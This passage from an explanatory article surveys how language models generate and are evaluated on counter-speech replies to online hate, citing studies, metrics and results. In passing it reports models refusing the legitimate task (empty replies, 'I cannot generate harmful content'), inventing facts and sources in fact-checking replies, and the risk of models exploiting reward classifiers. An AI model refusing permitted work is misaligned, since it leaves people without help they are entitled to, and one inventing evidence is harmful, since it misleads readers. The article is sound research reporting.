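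In one older experiment, Chung and colleagues put the original pairs from the English part of CONAN in the training data and paraphrases of the same hateful posts in the test data. Each paraphrase kept its original reply, so the "correct" answers in the test were also in the training data, and a model could do well by memorising them.

One of their models, trained only on CONAN, largely repeated replies from its training data. On the expert's new test set, NGO raters gave its answers to anti-Muslim posts an average of 2.65 out of 5 for suitability. For posts attacking other groups, where a memorised defence of Islam was no use, the average fell to 1.47. GPT-2 was pretrained on a much wider range of text before being fine-tuned on CONAN, and its average fell only from 2.67 to 2.26.

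## How does a language model write a counter-speech reply?

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. Researchers have tried to get better replies by changing the model's training, adjusting the probabilities as it writes, giving it more information, and discarding its worse attempts. Most of these methods address a particular fault in earlier systems.

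### Learning from pairs

The first generators learned from pairs of hateful posts and replies. During fine-tuning, the software checks how much probability the model gives to each word of the reply that a person wrote. The total error, called the loss, is

loss = −[log p(x₁ | S) + log p(x₂ | S, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | S, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here, S is the post, and x₁ to xₙ are the words of the reply. The term p(x₂ | S, x₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second word, given the post and the first word.

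Suppose the post is the comment about refugees and benefits, and the reply in the training data is "Most refugees flee war." If the model gives these four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is about 4.8, using natural logarithms. Training changes the model slightly to lower the loss. If the probability of "flee" rises to 0.4, the loss falls to about 3.4.

The loss doesn't measure whether a reply is true, kind or convincing. Stock phrases also tend to get a low loss, because a sentence that fits under almost any post will often be close to the training reply. Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini noted in *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* that early generators lacked enough good data and tended to write generic, repetitive replies. Such a generator might answer the refugee comment with "Hateful language is unacceptable."

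### Picking the best of many

In 2021 Zhu and Bhat tried to make replies more varied and more relevant with a system called Generate, Prune, Select. Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *CounterGeDi*, describe its three stages:

1. A neural network generates a large pool of varied replies.
2. A classifier discards the ungrammatical ones.
3. The system selects the reply that best matches the post.

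To match texts by meaning, the software turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The method can only select replies that are in its pool. If the pool came from CONAN, whose replies defend Muslims, the best match for the refugee comment might be a sentence about Muslims paying taxes. Saha and colleagues compared the system with DialoGPT, a model similar to GPT-2 that was trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. They fine-tuned DialoGPT on the same kind of pairs. On CONAN, Generate, Prune, Select was slightly more fluent (0.82 against 0.78) but scored only 0.18 for novelty, against 0.84 for DialoGPT, which means it mostly reused existing replies.

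### Steering the choice of words

Neither of these systems lets users choose a tone. Saha and colleagues wanted the people who answer hate to be able to ask for a more polite, less toxic or more emotional reply. While DialoGPT writes, their system uses a second model to adjust the probability of each next word:

P(word | text so far, polite) ∝ P(word | text so far) × P(polite | text so far and word)^ω

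The first factor on the right comes from DialoGPT. The second factor is the probability that the text is polite if the reply continues with that word. The second model estimates this probability by comparing how likely the text would be in polite writing and in other writing. The weight ω sets how strongly politeness counts, and the sign ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the reply to the refugee comment so far is "That is a", and DialoGPT gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6 and "harmful" 0.4. Suppose also that the second model gives the text a 0.1 chance of being polite with "stupid" and a 0.6 chance with "harmful". When ω is 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.24, so "harmful" has a probability of 80% after rescaling. When ω is 2, its probability is 96%.

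To control several attributes at once, the system multiplies by one such factor for each attribute, and each factor has its own weight. Saha and colleagues used 0.3 for politeness, 0.3 for low toxicity and 0.4 for an emotion. They also let DialoGPT write the first ten tokens without steering.

The steering worked according to the researchers' automatic measures. Average politeness, on a scale from 0 to 7, rose from 3.91 to 4.54 on CONAN and from 5.24 to 6.05 on the Reddit data. But a reply can have the right tone and make no sense. One reply to a post about privilege, steered toward joy, included "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather." On CONAN, the automatic joy score nearly doubled, but human raters found less joy in the steered replies than in the unsteered ones. The raters judged only 20 examples for each attribute and dataset, so this result may be partly due to chance.

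### Asking for a strategy

A polite reply can still use the wrong argument. Researchers then trained models on replies labelled by strategy, such as those in IntentCONAN, so that a user could choose which strategy the reply used. If the user chose "question", the model might answer the refugee comment with "How many refugees have you asked about why they came?" If they chose "denounce", it might write, "That's a prejudice about people you've never met."

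*Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* describes a more elaborate version called CoARL, which trains a model in three phases. The model first learns to explain what a hateful post implies, because such posts are often short and leave the main point unsaid. It then learns to write replies that are positive, informative, questioning or denouncing. In the last phase, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to produce replies with higher rewards. The reward is higher for replies that are non-toxic and rated effective by the scoring system.

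CoARL beat earlier specialised systems in automatic and human evaluations, but performed only about as well as general models such as ChatGPT, which had no special training for the task.

### Prompting a general model

A developer can prompt a general model with just an instruction and a post (zero-shot), or add one example pair of post and reply (one-shot) or several (few-shot). They can change the reply's strategy by rewriting a sentence of the instruction.

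In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) compared three instructions. In the first, they asked only for a counter-speech reply to the post. In the second, they asked for one "so that it could lead to low incivility in the follow-up conversations", and in the third, for one "so that the hater comes back and has constructive engagement". Given the refugee comment, a model following the third instruction might end its reply with a sincere question. But the model can't check whether its reply will have the requested effect, and can only imitate writing that seems to fit the request.

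Prompting did not eliminate generic replies. *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models* (Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT's replies were repetitive and generic, while a fine-tuned GPT-2 had trouble recognising the hate. Prompted models also sometimes refuse the task. Meta's Llama 2, which Hong and colleagues used, returned an empty reply to some posts, and its larger version did so less often.

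### Training towards a civil conversation

Hong and colleagues also tried to train a model to write replies that have the desired effect. They collected conversations from 39 Reddit forums that were likely to contain abuse, found hateful comments that someone had countered, and looked at what happened next. They wanted either the conversation to be civil or the original poster to return with a comment that wasn't hateful.

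They scored the incivility that followed a reply r as

S(r) = αU(r) − (1 − α)C(r)

U(r) is the sum, over all users, of the square root of each user's number of uncivil comments. C(r) is the same sum for civil comments. α is set to 0.8, so incivility counts four times as much as civility. Because of the square roots, the same number of comments counts for more when it comes from more users. Four uncivil comments from one person add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score, while one each from four people adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

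The researchers then trained classifiers to predict these outcomes from the post and the reply alone, and used the results in three ways. One was to generate five or ten replies and keep the one with the best prediction. Another was to fine-tune Llama 2 only on pairs that a civil conversation or a non-hateful return had actually followed. The third was reinforcement learning with the reward

R = r − β·KL

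Here r is 2 for the best predicted outcome, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model might produce strange text that the classifier scores highly. A warning that the refugee commenter's boss can see the post might get an r of 0, and a friendly question an r of 2.

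Hong and colleagues report that their methods moved replies towards the desired outcomes, but they predicted these outcomes rather than observing them. They didn't post any replies, and considered doing so difficult and arguably unethical. The classifiers that supplied the rewards also judged the results, so a model that had learned to exploit their mistakes would have scored well. Such classifiers were often wrong about which of two replies would lead to a more civil conversation, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.66 to 0.75. The Reddit data also can't show that a reply caused what followed, because a mild poster may get a mild reply and would have calmed down without it.

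### Looking up the facts

A civil reply can still be false, so in 2021 Chung and colleagues supplied models with news and encyclopaedia text. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) did this on a much larger scale, collecting 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union and splitting them into about 3.2 million paragraphs. They left out the open web to avoid misinformation.

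For each hateful post, their system finds the three closest paragraphs and has a language model summarise them. The model then uses the post and the summaries to write a reply of at most two sentences. The researchers tried three search methods with four models. One method, BM25, ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the post, giving more weight to rare words. For the refugee comment, it might return a paragraph on the benefits of educating refugees. The other two compare embeddings and can match "refugees" with "asylum seekers".

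The researchers asked 26 volunteers to rate nine replies to each of ten posts. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retrieval with the better embedding method raised the average factuality score from 1.89 to 2.41 on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters called the replies effective 191 times out of 260, up from 148 without retrieval. The effectiveness ratings reflect perceived persuasiveness, as the researchers did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

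Retrieval doesn't guarantee that a reply sticks to its sources. Damo and colleagues used another model to compare GPT-4o-mini's replies with the retrieved text. On average, it gave a 4% probability that the text contradicted the reply, 31% that it supported the reply and 65% that it did neither. A reply that the text neither supports nor contradicts may be a harmless appeal to fairness or an invented claim, so they warn against treating the low rate of contradiction as a direct measure of how often the model invents facts.

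The reply also depends on the choice of library. The UN part has 3,784 documents filed under migrants but only 178 under Jews and 164 under LGBT+ people. Its language is more formal than that of social media. For the refugee comment, it could supply the legal definition of a refugee, but probably not what refugees receive in that town.

### How small can the model be?

An NGO may not want to send hateful posts about its clients to a technology company, and may not be able to afford a large model. Muhammad and colleagues therefore tested six models small enough to run on modest hardware, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They prompted the models with zero, one or 20 examples, and also tried fine-tuning them on pairs from CONAN and its successors.

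Fine-tuning gave no clear advantage. Fine-tuned replies had the highest average toxicity score of the four methods, although the score was still low, and some came across as confrontational. One-shot prompting had the best overall automatic score, so the researchers showed replies from that method to 54 people. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that these raters put in each of three categories.

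| Model | Relevant and specific | Constructive or empathic | Supporting the hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.1 | 94.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 47.0 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 47.8 | 70.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.8 | 78.2 | 4.4 |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 8.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| SmolLM, 135 million | 15.9 | 24.4 | 36.7 |

The smallest models were unusable. The 135-million-parameter one might well have agreed with the refugee comment. Larger models weren't always better, since SmolLM with 1.7 billion parameters supported the hate more often than Llama with 1 billion. Raters agreed only weakly, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by differences in the raters' judgment.

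### Working out what the post claims

*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) presents FIRE, a system that first classifies the kind of hate it is answering. Its five categories are misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanising language and non-factual hostility, such as plain disgust. The category matters because a post that calls refugees vermin, for example, makes no claim that facts about asylum law could correct. FIRE uses two agents, which are language models that each do one job in the system. Both are copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

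1. A search model compares the post with 3,912 labelled examples and finds the category whose examples are most similar.
2. The system calculates the share of the post's nearest neighbours that belong to this category. If the share is low, it passes on examples from the two likeliest categories instead of one.
3. The first agent names the target and the category, gives its reasoning and writes a search query.
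4. The system searches the web if the category is misinformation, stereotype or conspiracy theory. It skips the search for the other two.
5. The second agent writes the reply.

The probability of the finished reply c is

P(c | h, Z) = P(c₁ | h, Z) × P(c₂ | c₁, h, Z) × …

where h is the post and Z is everything gathered in the first four steps. This is the same kind of word-by-word product that fine-tuning tries to raise. Here the developers leave the language models unchanged and improve their input. They trained only the search model.

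FIRE would probably label the refugee comment a stereotype and search for research on why refugees choose a country. It might instead label the comment misinformation, since even the human annotators had trouble telling the two apart. That mistake would do little harm here because both labels lead to a search.

FIRE scored 0.969 for factuality, compared with 0.810 for the best competing system. This comparison favours FIRE, because the score depends on whether a particular set of evidence supports the reply, and many of the competitors had no access to evidence. Tests that removed parts of FIRE are more informative. The score fell to 0.832 without web search and to 0.62 without the first agent, which analyses the post, so the analysis seems to have mattered even more than the search. In 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, thirty raters also preferred FIRE's replies to those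 of a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

One of these comparisons concerned the claim that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. The Llama model's reply was that "integration varies across countries", which partly concedes the claim. FIRE's reply gave Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, as a counter-example. One counter-example is enough to disprove a claim about all Muslims, but few stereotypes are about every member of a group. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo and colleagues classed 47 English posts as universal claims and 339 as claims about most members of a group. Someone who thinks most refugees come for the benefits can accept many exceptions without changing their mind.

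The same researchers tested whether such labels help a model write better replies. They gave it one of four inputs:

- the post alone
- the post and the belief it implies, such as "refugees want benefits"
- the post and labels for how openly it expresses the hate and the stereotype, how far it generalises and what kind of trait it attributes to the group
- the post, the implied belief and the labels

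For the refugee comment, the trait label would be "economic/parasitic drain".

Nine native speakers, three per language, rated replies by Mistral's Ministral model to 25 posts in English, Spanish and Italian. In English, the average scores for the four inputs were 3.89, 3.64, 4.53 and 4.63 out of 5. When raters chose their favourite reply, the fullest input won 42 of 75 votes in English, 33 in Spanish and 58 in Italian. Stating only the implied belief did not consistently help, perhaps because most of the posts already stated it openly.

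Two things make the result look better than it would be in practice. People wrote or checked the labels, whereas a working system would have to produce them for each new post and would sometimes get them wrong. Raters also scored factuality by the number of specific facts, which favours long replies. In the paper's Italian example, the reply generated from the fullest input is roughly twice as long as the reply generated from the post alone, and both are far longer than most social media comments.

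### Stock phrases and invented facts

Better input doesn't remove all the old faults. Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) examined them in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, a test on conspiracy theories, which often carry antisemitic or racist ideas. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral each replied to 152 posts from X about subjects such as the "deep state" and chemtrails. The prompt offered four strategies: correcting the facts, giving another explanation, telling a story and encouraging critical thinking. The researchers then judged all 456 replies by hand.

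Llama 3 began 181 sentences with some version of "It's important to". Only 3 of the 456 replies told a story successfully. When the models encouraged critical thinking, they usually just stated that it is essential. They also offered sympathy that nobody had asked for. GPT-4o treated fear or anxiety as the main motive in 52% of posts, while the researchers saw it in fewer than 5%. A reply to the refugee comment might likewise open with "It's natural to feel concerned about refugees", which implies that there is something to fear.

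About 10% of the replies that tried to correct facts contained made-up information or called true events false. Many of these errors were hard to spot, such as a correct number from the wrong report or a partly genuine quotation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for stories only, about 60% of its replies contained a story. One was about "Jessica the pilot", who doesn't exist.

All three models date from 2024, and two of them were small, so newer models may invent less. The setting probably matters too. Lisker and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo talked to conspiracy believers about their own theories. Of the 128 claims checked in that experiment, one was misleading and none was false. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that short AI dialogues worked even soon after an event, when there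 was little evidence to cite.

*Just the Facts* (2026) found that a single message tailored to the person, without a conversation, also reduced conspiracy beliefs. The effect shrank substantially only when researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. If the effect depends mostly on accurate evidence, invented evidence is a serious fault even in a well-written reply.

### Repeating the hate

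A reply usually has to mention a claim to rebut it, and a careless reply can spread the claim further. Mistral used hashtags in 41 of its 152 replies to conspiracy theories, and some of the models' hashtags, such as #QAnon, promoted the theory being discussed. GPT-4o was better at not repeating harmful content, which the researchers acknowledge is hard even for people.

Giving a model more information about a stereotype can make the problem worse. One post in the study by Damo and colleagues insults women who want an abortion. When Ministral was given only the post, it defended the women's dignity without repeating the insult. When it was also given the implied belief and all the labels, it quoted a sexual slur and denied that such women are "criminals", which the post had not called them. The word probably came from the trait label "moral/criminal threat". Similarly, the label "economic/parasitic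 drain" could lead a model to assure readers that refugees are not parasites, when the original comment never used the word.

A developer can tell the model not to repeat slurs, or check for them before anyone posts the reply. Stereotypes are harder to filter out because a reply can repeat one without using any offensive word. For example, "Not all refugees come for the benefits" implies that many do. The reply could instead point out that most refugees never leave their own region, which avoids restating the claim.

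### Preaching and safety guardrails

Lisker and colleagues also found many replies patronising. The models often divided the world into right and wrong and presented bodies such as the World Health Organization as infallible. The researchers warn that this may alienate people who already distrust institutions. Replying to the refugee comment with a lecture on the value of diversity could have the same effect, since the poster complained about money.

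Guardrails, the safety measures that keep a model from producing harmful text, may be part of the cause. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) compared replies written with and without them. The replies without guardrails were significantly more cogent, or better argued (p = 0.017). They were also more direct and rarely toxic. Suitability ratings hardly differed. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement, but the result suggests that guardrails can weaken an argument without making the reply noticeably safer.

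Guardrails can also make a model refuse to write a reply. In tests by Muhammad and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model refused 10.1% of requests and the 3-billion-parameter model refused 4.5%, with answers such as "I cannot generate harmful content". A volunteer can easily discard a refusal, but an automatic system that posted one under the refugee comment would confuse readers. Switching off the guardrails would avoid some refusals but make it easier to write hateful posts with the same tool, so an NGO that did this would need to control who could use it.

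## How do researchers judge a generated reply?

Most researchers judge their models' replies without ever posting them. They compare the replies with ones written by people, measure properties such as toxicity, or ask people or other language models to rate them. These methods often give conflicting results, and none of them measures what a poster does after reading a reply.

### Counting shared words

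The oldest automatic scores compare a generated reply with a reference, which is a reply that a person wrote to the same post. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the generated reply's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, originally measured how much of the reference appears in the generated text. A common version works in both directions:

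ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference reply to the refugee comment is "Refugees come here because they are fleeing war", and two models write:

- Reply A: "Refugees come here because they are poor."
- Reply B: "Would you leave your home and family for a benefit cheque?"

Reply A shares six words with the reference, so it scores 2 × 6 / (7 + 8) = 0.8. Reply B shares none and scores 0, even though it challenges the poster's point and reply A partly concedes it. A post can have many good answers, but only those that use the same words as the reference get a high overlap score.

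BERTScore compares meanings instead. It turns each word into an embedding that reflects its context, matches it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. Reply B would get some credit because leaving home is close in meaning to fleeing. Reply A would probably still score higher, since most of its words are identical to the reference's.

*CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with ratings from five people with research experience in hate speech. These experts rated 7,926 machine-written replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and "suitableness", meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it. The comparison used rank correlation, where 1 means that a score ranks the replies as the experts did and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. For suitableness, the correlation was 0.01 for the simplest version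 of BLEU, 0.20 for one version of ROUGE and 0.25 for BERTScore.

### Diversity and toxicity

Some scores don't need a reference. Diversity scores measure whether a generator keeps writing the same thing. One version is

Diversity = 1 − [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ROUGE(mᵢ, mⱼ)

where m₁ to mₙ are the generator's replies. The formula takes the average similarity between every reply and every other reply and subtracts it from 1. If a generator writes three replies, and the similarities between the pairs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the diversity is 0.6. A generator that answers every post with "Hateful language is unacceptable" has a diversity of 0. But one that writes different nonsense each time scores close to 1.

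Researchers measure toxicity by running a classifier such as Perspective API on the reply instead of the post. The classifier detects insults, but it doesn't show whether the reply answers the post. For example, "I see what you mean" would get a low toxicity score as a reply to a hateful comment about refugees, even though it doesn't dispute the comment.

### Language models as judges

A language model can rate a reply without a reference if the prompt describes what to look for. In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024) had models score replies on five criteria taken from NGO guidelines and found that the scores agreed well with people's ratings. Hengle and colleagues point out that this test covered only 180 replies and had no expert ratings.

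Hengle and colleagues also tried to improve the instructions. They had a model draft scoring steps, tested the drafts on replies that experts had rated, and had the model rewrite the steps using the cases where its scores differed most from the experts'. With these steps, GPT-4's correlation with the experts on suitableness rose from 0.41 to 0.57, while Llama 3's reached only 0.28.

A judge can rank replies in roughly the right order and still give them the wrong scores. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) therefore measured agreement on the scores themselves, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). They tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,400 human-written replies from the CSEval collection. No model got above 0.20 when scoring replies one at a time, and the best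 reached 0.25 when choosing the better of two replies to the same post. On suitableness, no model clearly beat random guessing in either test.

The experts in this test gave half of the human-written replies the lowest score for suitableness, and gave none of them full marks for coherence. Overlap scores use these same replies as references, so a generator that copied them word for word would score perfectly, even though half of them are unsuitable to post by the experts' ratings.

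Language models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. When comparing replies for coherence, two models reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither got above 0.21 with the experts. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In their work on stereotypes, Damo and colleagues used three small language models as judges, including two that also appeared in their experiments, and checked for bias partly by confirming that the three agreed.

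Alali and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4, and the ones they tested are no longer new. Today's best models may be better judges, but researchers would have to compare their judgments with people's to find out.

Classifiers that check whether a reply uses the requested strategy need the same scrutiny. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy question comparisons between generators when the classifier used to make them is only modestly accurate.

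### What people prefer

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but their answers depend on the question. *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, asked 29 people to read 60 hateful tweets, each with replies from three systems. Two used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to fill in templates, such as a request not to say a certain thing about a certain group. The third, ChatGPT, wrote without templates.

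Participants assessed quality by answering whether the reply showed an understanding of the poster and whether it named the right target. For perceived effectiveness, they answered whether the reply would make targets feel better and whether it would help other users empathise with them. Asked to pick a favourite, they chose ChatGPT's reply 41% of the time, GPT-3's 35% and GPT-2's 17%, and rejected all three in the remaining 7% of cases.

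Zheng and colleagues concluded that a reply's quality predicted whether people preferred it, but its perceived effectiveness did not. If so, people may like a reply because it is accurate and on topic without expecting it to help anyone. Average effectiveness ratings were middling, between 3.15 and 3.50 out of 5.

However, the analysis behind this conclusion used only the ratings of the reply each person had chosen, and tested whether those ratings predicted which system had written it. This shows how favourite ChatGPT replies differed from favourite GPT-2 replies, but not why people chose them. For example, favourites that named the right target were less likely to be ChatGPT's, probably because ChatGPT named the target less often than the other systems, since nobody had told it to.

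Some participants gave reasons for rejecting all three replies. One found them "too soft" for such a hateful post, and another thought the poster should simply be banned.

### Can readers tell that a machine wrote it?

A reply may have less influence if it sounds machine-written. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared about 29,000 human-written replies with 54,000 from Llama 2. About half of the human replies came from ordinary Reddit users and half from paid workers. The machine replies came from four methods: simple prompting, writing several replies and selecting one, training towards a good outcome, and fine-tuning on existing pairs.

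Two research assistants then labelled a sample of replies as human or machine. Their F1 score was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the first three methods but only 0.55, close to guessing, for fine-tuned replies. A classifier trained for the task reached 0.86 on the fine-tuned replies, so these replies differed from human ones in ways the assistants missed.

The machine replies were a little more polite, averaging 2.37 compared with 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 7. Those trained to produce a good outcome were the most polite but also the least specific, with a median score of 1.5 out of 5 for how closely they addressed the post. The assistants also mistook several of the paid workers' stock replies for machine output, including "Use of such language or words is not acceptable."

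Sounding human is therefore a poor test of quality. Reddit users' own replies were often specific, but they were also ruder than the others.

### Does context make a reply better?

The largest of these rating studies, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether replies improve when the model knows more about the situation. It distinguishes adaptation, which fits a reply to the community or conversation, from personalisation, which fits it to the poster. Under the refugee comment, an adapted reply might refer to something said earlier in the thread, while a personalised one might mention rent because the poster often complains about it.

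The researchers used a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and told it to reply as a Reddit moderator. They varied what else it received:

- up to two earlier messages from the thread
- ten of the poster's earlier comments, or a summary of twenty
- fine-tuning on Multi-Target CONAN, on the Reddit replies that Qian and colleagues collected from paid workers, or on ordinary conversations from political forums

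The resulting 36 configurations each generated replies to the same 128 toxic comments from five American political forums on Reddit, producing 4,608 replies in total. Most of the comments were obscene or insulting, but some, such as one that just called somebody an idiot, were not hate speech.

The researchers ranked the configurations by seven automatic scores. They then chose seven configurations for people to rate: the baseline, which saw only the toxic comment, and the best and worst of those that used adaptation, personalisation or both. They picked the 20 most typical replies from each.

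Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk rated these replies from 1 to 5. One group of 2,444 people saw only the comment and the reply. Another group of 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the poster's habits. Both groups rated each reply's relevance, suitability as counter-speech and truthfulness, and how likely it was that AI had written it. They also rated whether the reply would persuade the poster to return in a civil manner, and whether it would steer the whole conversation back to civility.

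The table compares the ratings with the baseline's and shows two kinds of failure among all 128 replies from each configuration. A reply counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5 on Perspective API, and as "unframed" if it contains no sign of moderation, such as telling the poster to do something or appealing to a norm.

| Training and added context | Toxic | Unframed | Ratings against the baseline |
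|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no context (baseline) | 0% | 0% | – |
| No fine-tuning; thread | 0% | 0% | Similar or better |
| No fine-tuning; thread and poster's comments | 0% | 0% | Similar or better |
| Multi-Target CONAN and political forums | 13.3% | 80.5% | Worse |
| Paid workers' Reddit replies; poster's comments | 5.5% | 35.9% | Worse |
| Multi-Target CONAN and paid workers' Reddit replies; poster's comments | 3.1% | 65.6% | Worse |
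| Multi-Target CONAN and political forums; thread and poster's comments | 8.6% | 90.6% | Worse |

Context helped a little when the researchers simply put it in the prompt. Among raters who saw no context, the version with the thread and the poster's past comments did significantly better than the baseline on suitability and on persuading the poster. Among raters who did see the context, the version with only the thread did significantly better than the baseline on persuading the poster. Most other gains over the baseline were not statistically significant. The two groups favoured different versions, so it is unclear whether adding the poster's past comments helps more than the thread alone.

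The paper plots the sizes of these differences but doesn't list the numbers. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant difference could still be small. In an earlier version of the study, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024), the differences between configurations were smaller among raters who had seen the context.

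### Why the other versions did worse

Raters judged all four fine-tuned configurations worse than the baseline on almost every measure. They did find the fine-tuned replies less artificial, which fits what Song and colleagues found about such replies.

The third and last rows of the table used the same thread and the same comments by the poster, but none of the replies was unframed without fine-tuning and 90.6% were with it, so context probably did not cause the unframed replies. Fine-tuning on Multi-Target CONAN multiplied the odds of an unframed reply by 7.3, and adding data from the political forums roughly doubled them again. The forum data also made toxic replies more likely, which is unsurprising because almost a fifth of its comment-reply pairs were toxic.

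Some failures are obvious. A fine-tuned model replied to one comment, "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." This isn't counter-speech, but a toxicity filter would let it through.

The "unframed" label is too broad, however. "Most refugees flee war" is a reasonable answer to the refugee comment, but it would count as a failure because it gives no instruction and appeals to no norm. Unframed replies did get lower suitability ratings: in random pairs of one unframed reply and one other reply, the unframed reply was rated lower more often than it was rated higher, by 44 percentage points. But the raters may partly have been responding to the moderator's voice that the prompt had asked for, and a volunteer writing as an ordinary user might not want to sound like a moderator.

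### When the scores and the raters disagree

Cima and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the automatic ranking of the seven configurations with the two human rankings. Tau is 1 when two rankings order all 21 pairs of configurations the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way.

The two groups of raters agreed on the order of 17 pairs and disagreed on 4 (tau = 0.62). The automatic ranking agreed with the raters who saw no context about as often as chance would predict (tau = −0.05). It agreed with the raters who saw the context on 6 pairs and disagreed on 15 (tau = −0.43). Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore in the automatic scores lowered this last tau to −0.71.

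The researchers measured relevance by the words a reply shared with the toxic comment, so repeating an insult would raise the score. They measured adaptation by how much a reply differed from the baseline's, whether or not the difference was an improvement. One fine-tuned model told a poster, "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'," which makes no sense but still counts as adaptation because it differs from the baseline's reply.

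These correlations are rough because they come from only seven configurations, six of which were chosen for their extreme automatic scores. They still show that a developer who picked a generator by these scores could have chosen one of the worst.

The raters' scores were also imprecise. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, averaged 0.004, and two raters gave the same reply the same score about 29% of the time. Most scores were in the middle or upper part of the scale, and people disagreed about which replies deserved the higher ones. One person's rating therefore provides almost no information about a particular reply, though averages over thousands of people can still reveal a difference between two generators.

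Llama 2 came out in 2023, and current models follow long instructions much better. They may make better use of a thread or a poster's history, or this context may help them less because their ordinary replies are already good. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, but judged its replies only by the automatic scores. Those scores matched the raters' judgments so poorly that they give little evidence of whether people would like the newer model's replies.

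### A rating is a prediction

In all of these studies, the people who judged a reply were not the people it was meant to persuade. Even an ideal rater can only guess how a poster will react. If a rater gives the empathetic reply to the refugee comment a 5 for persuasiveness, that score is the rater's opinion, and it would be the same whether the poster apologised, ignored the reply or came back angrier.

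Raters will probably guess wrong because they read the exchange calmly, for money, and without having just been contradicted in public. They may give high marks to a reply that would persuade them, although they never held the poster's view. They also judge each reply on its own, whereas a poster may have received dozens of similar ones.

Ratings don't measure effects on bystanders either. The crowdworkers in this study were in some ways bystanders, but they were asked whether the reply would steer the conversation back to civility. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the views or behaviour of people who saw the reply with those of people who didn't. Ratings also don't measure effects on targets, since a stranger's belief that a reply would comfort refugees is no evidence that it does.

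To find out whether replies change what posters do, researchers have to assign posters at random to receive a reply or none and then follow what they post. Cima and colleagues likewise describe their results as evidence of perceived persuasive potential, not actual persuasion. They also cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the post backfired.

### What ratings are good for

The best argument for ratings is that they are cheap, safe and quick enough to use before anyone runs a field experiment. This study paid each participant $0.70, or about $3,400 for the roughly 4,800 people whose answers counted. It found that four of its seven configurations were worse than doing nothing special. Finding this out on a live platform would have meant sending hundreds of bad replies to real users.

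Some of those replies could have done harm. One fine-tuned model wrote about killing people so that they wouldn't grow up to vote for Democrats. No rater saw that reply, because the researchers had selected typical replies for rating and the toxic ones were outliers. A developer screening a generator should therefore also check its worst replies. Automatic toxicity scores are useful for finding these, though they can't identify the best replies.

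Ratings work for screening because some faults, such as agreeing with the hate, inventing a statistic or misunderstanding the post, make a reply unfit to send however the poster would react. Ratings are much less useful for choosing between two competent replies, such as a factual and an empathetic answer to the refugee comment. That choice depends on how people react to the replies, which raters can only guess.

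## Who decides what a good reply is?

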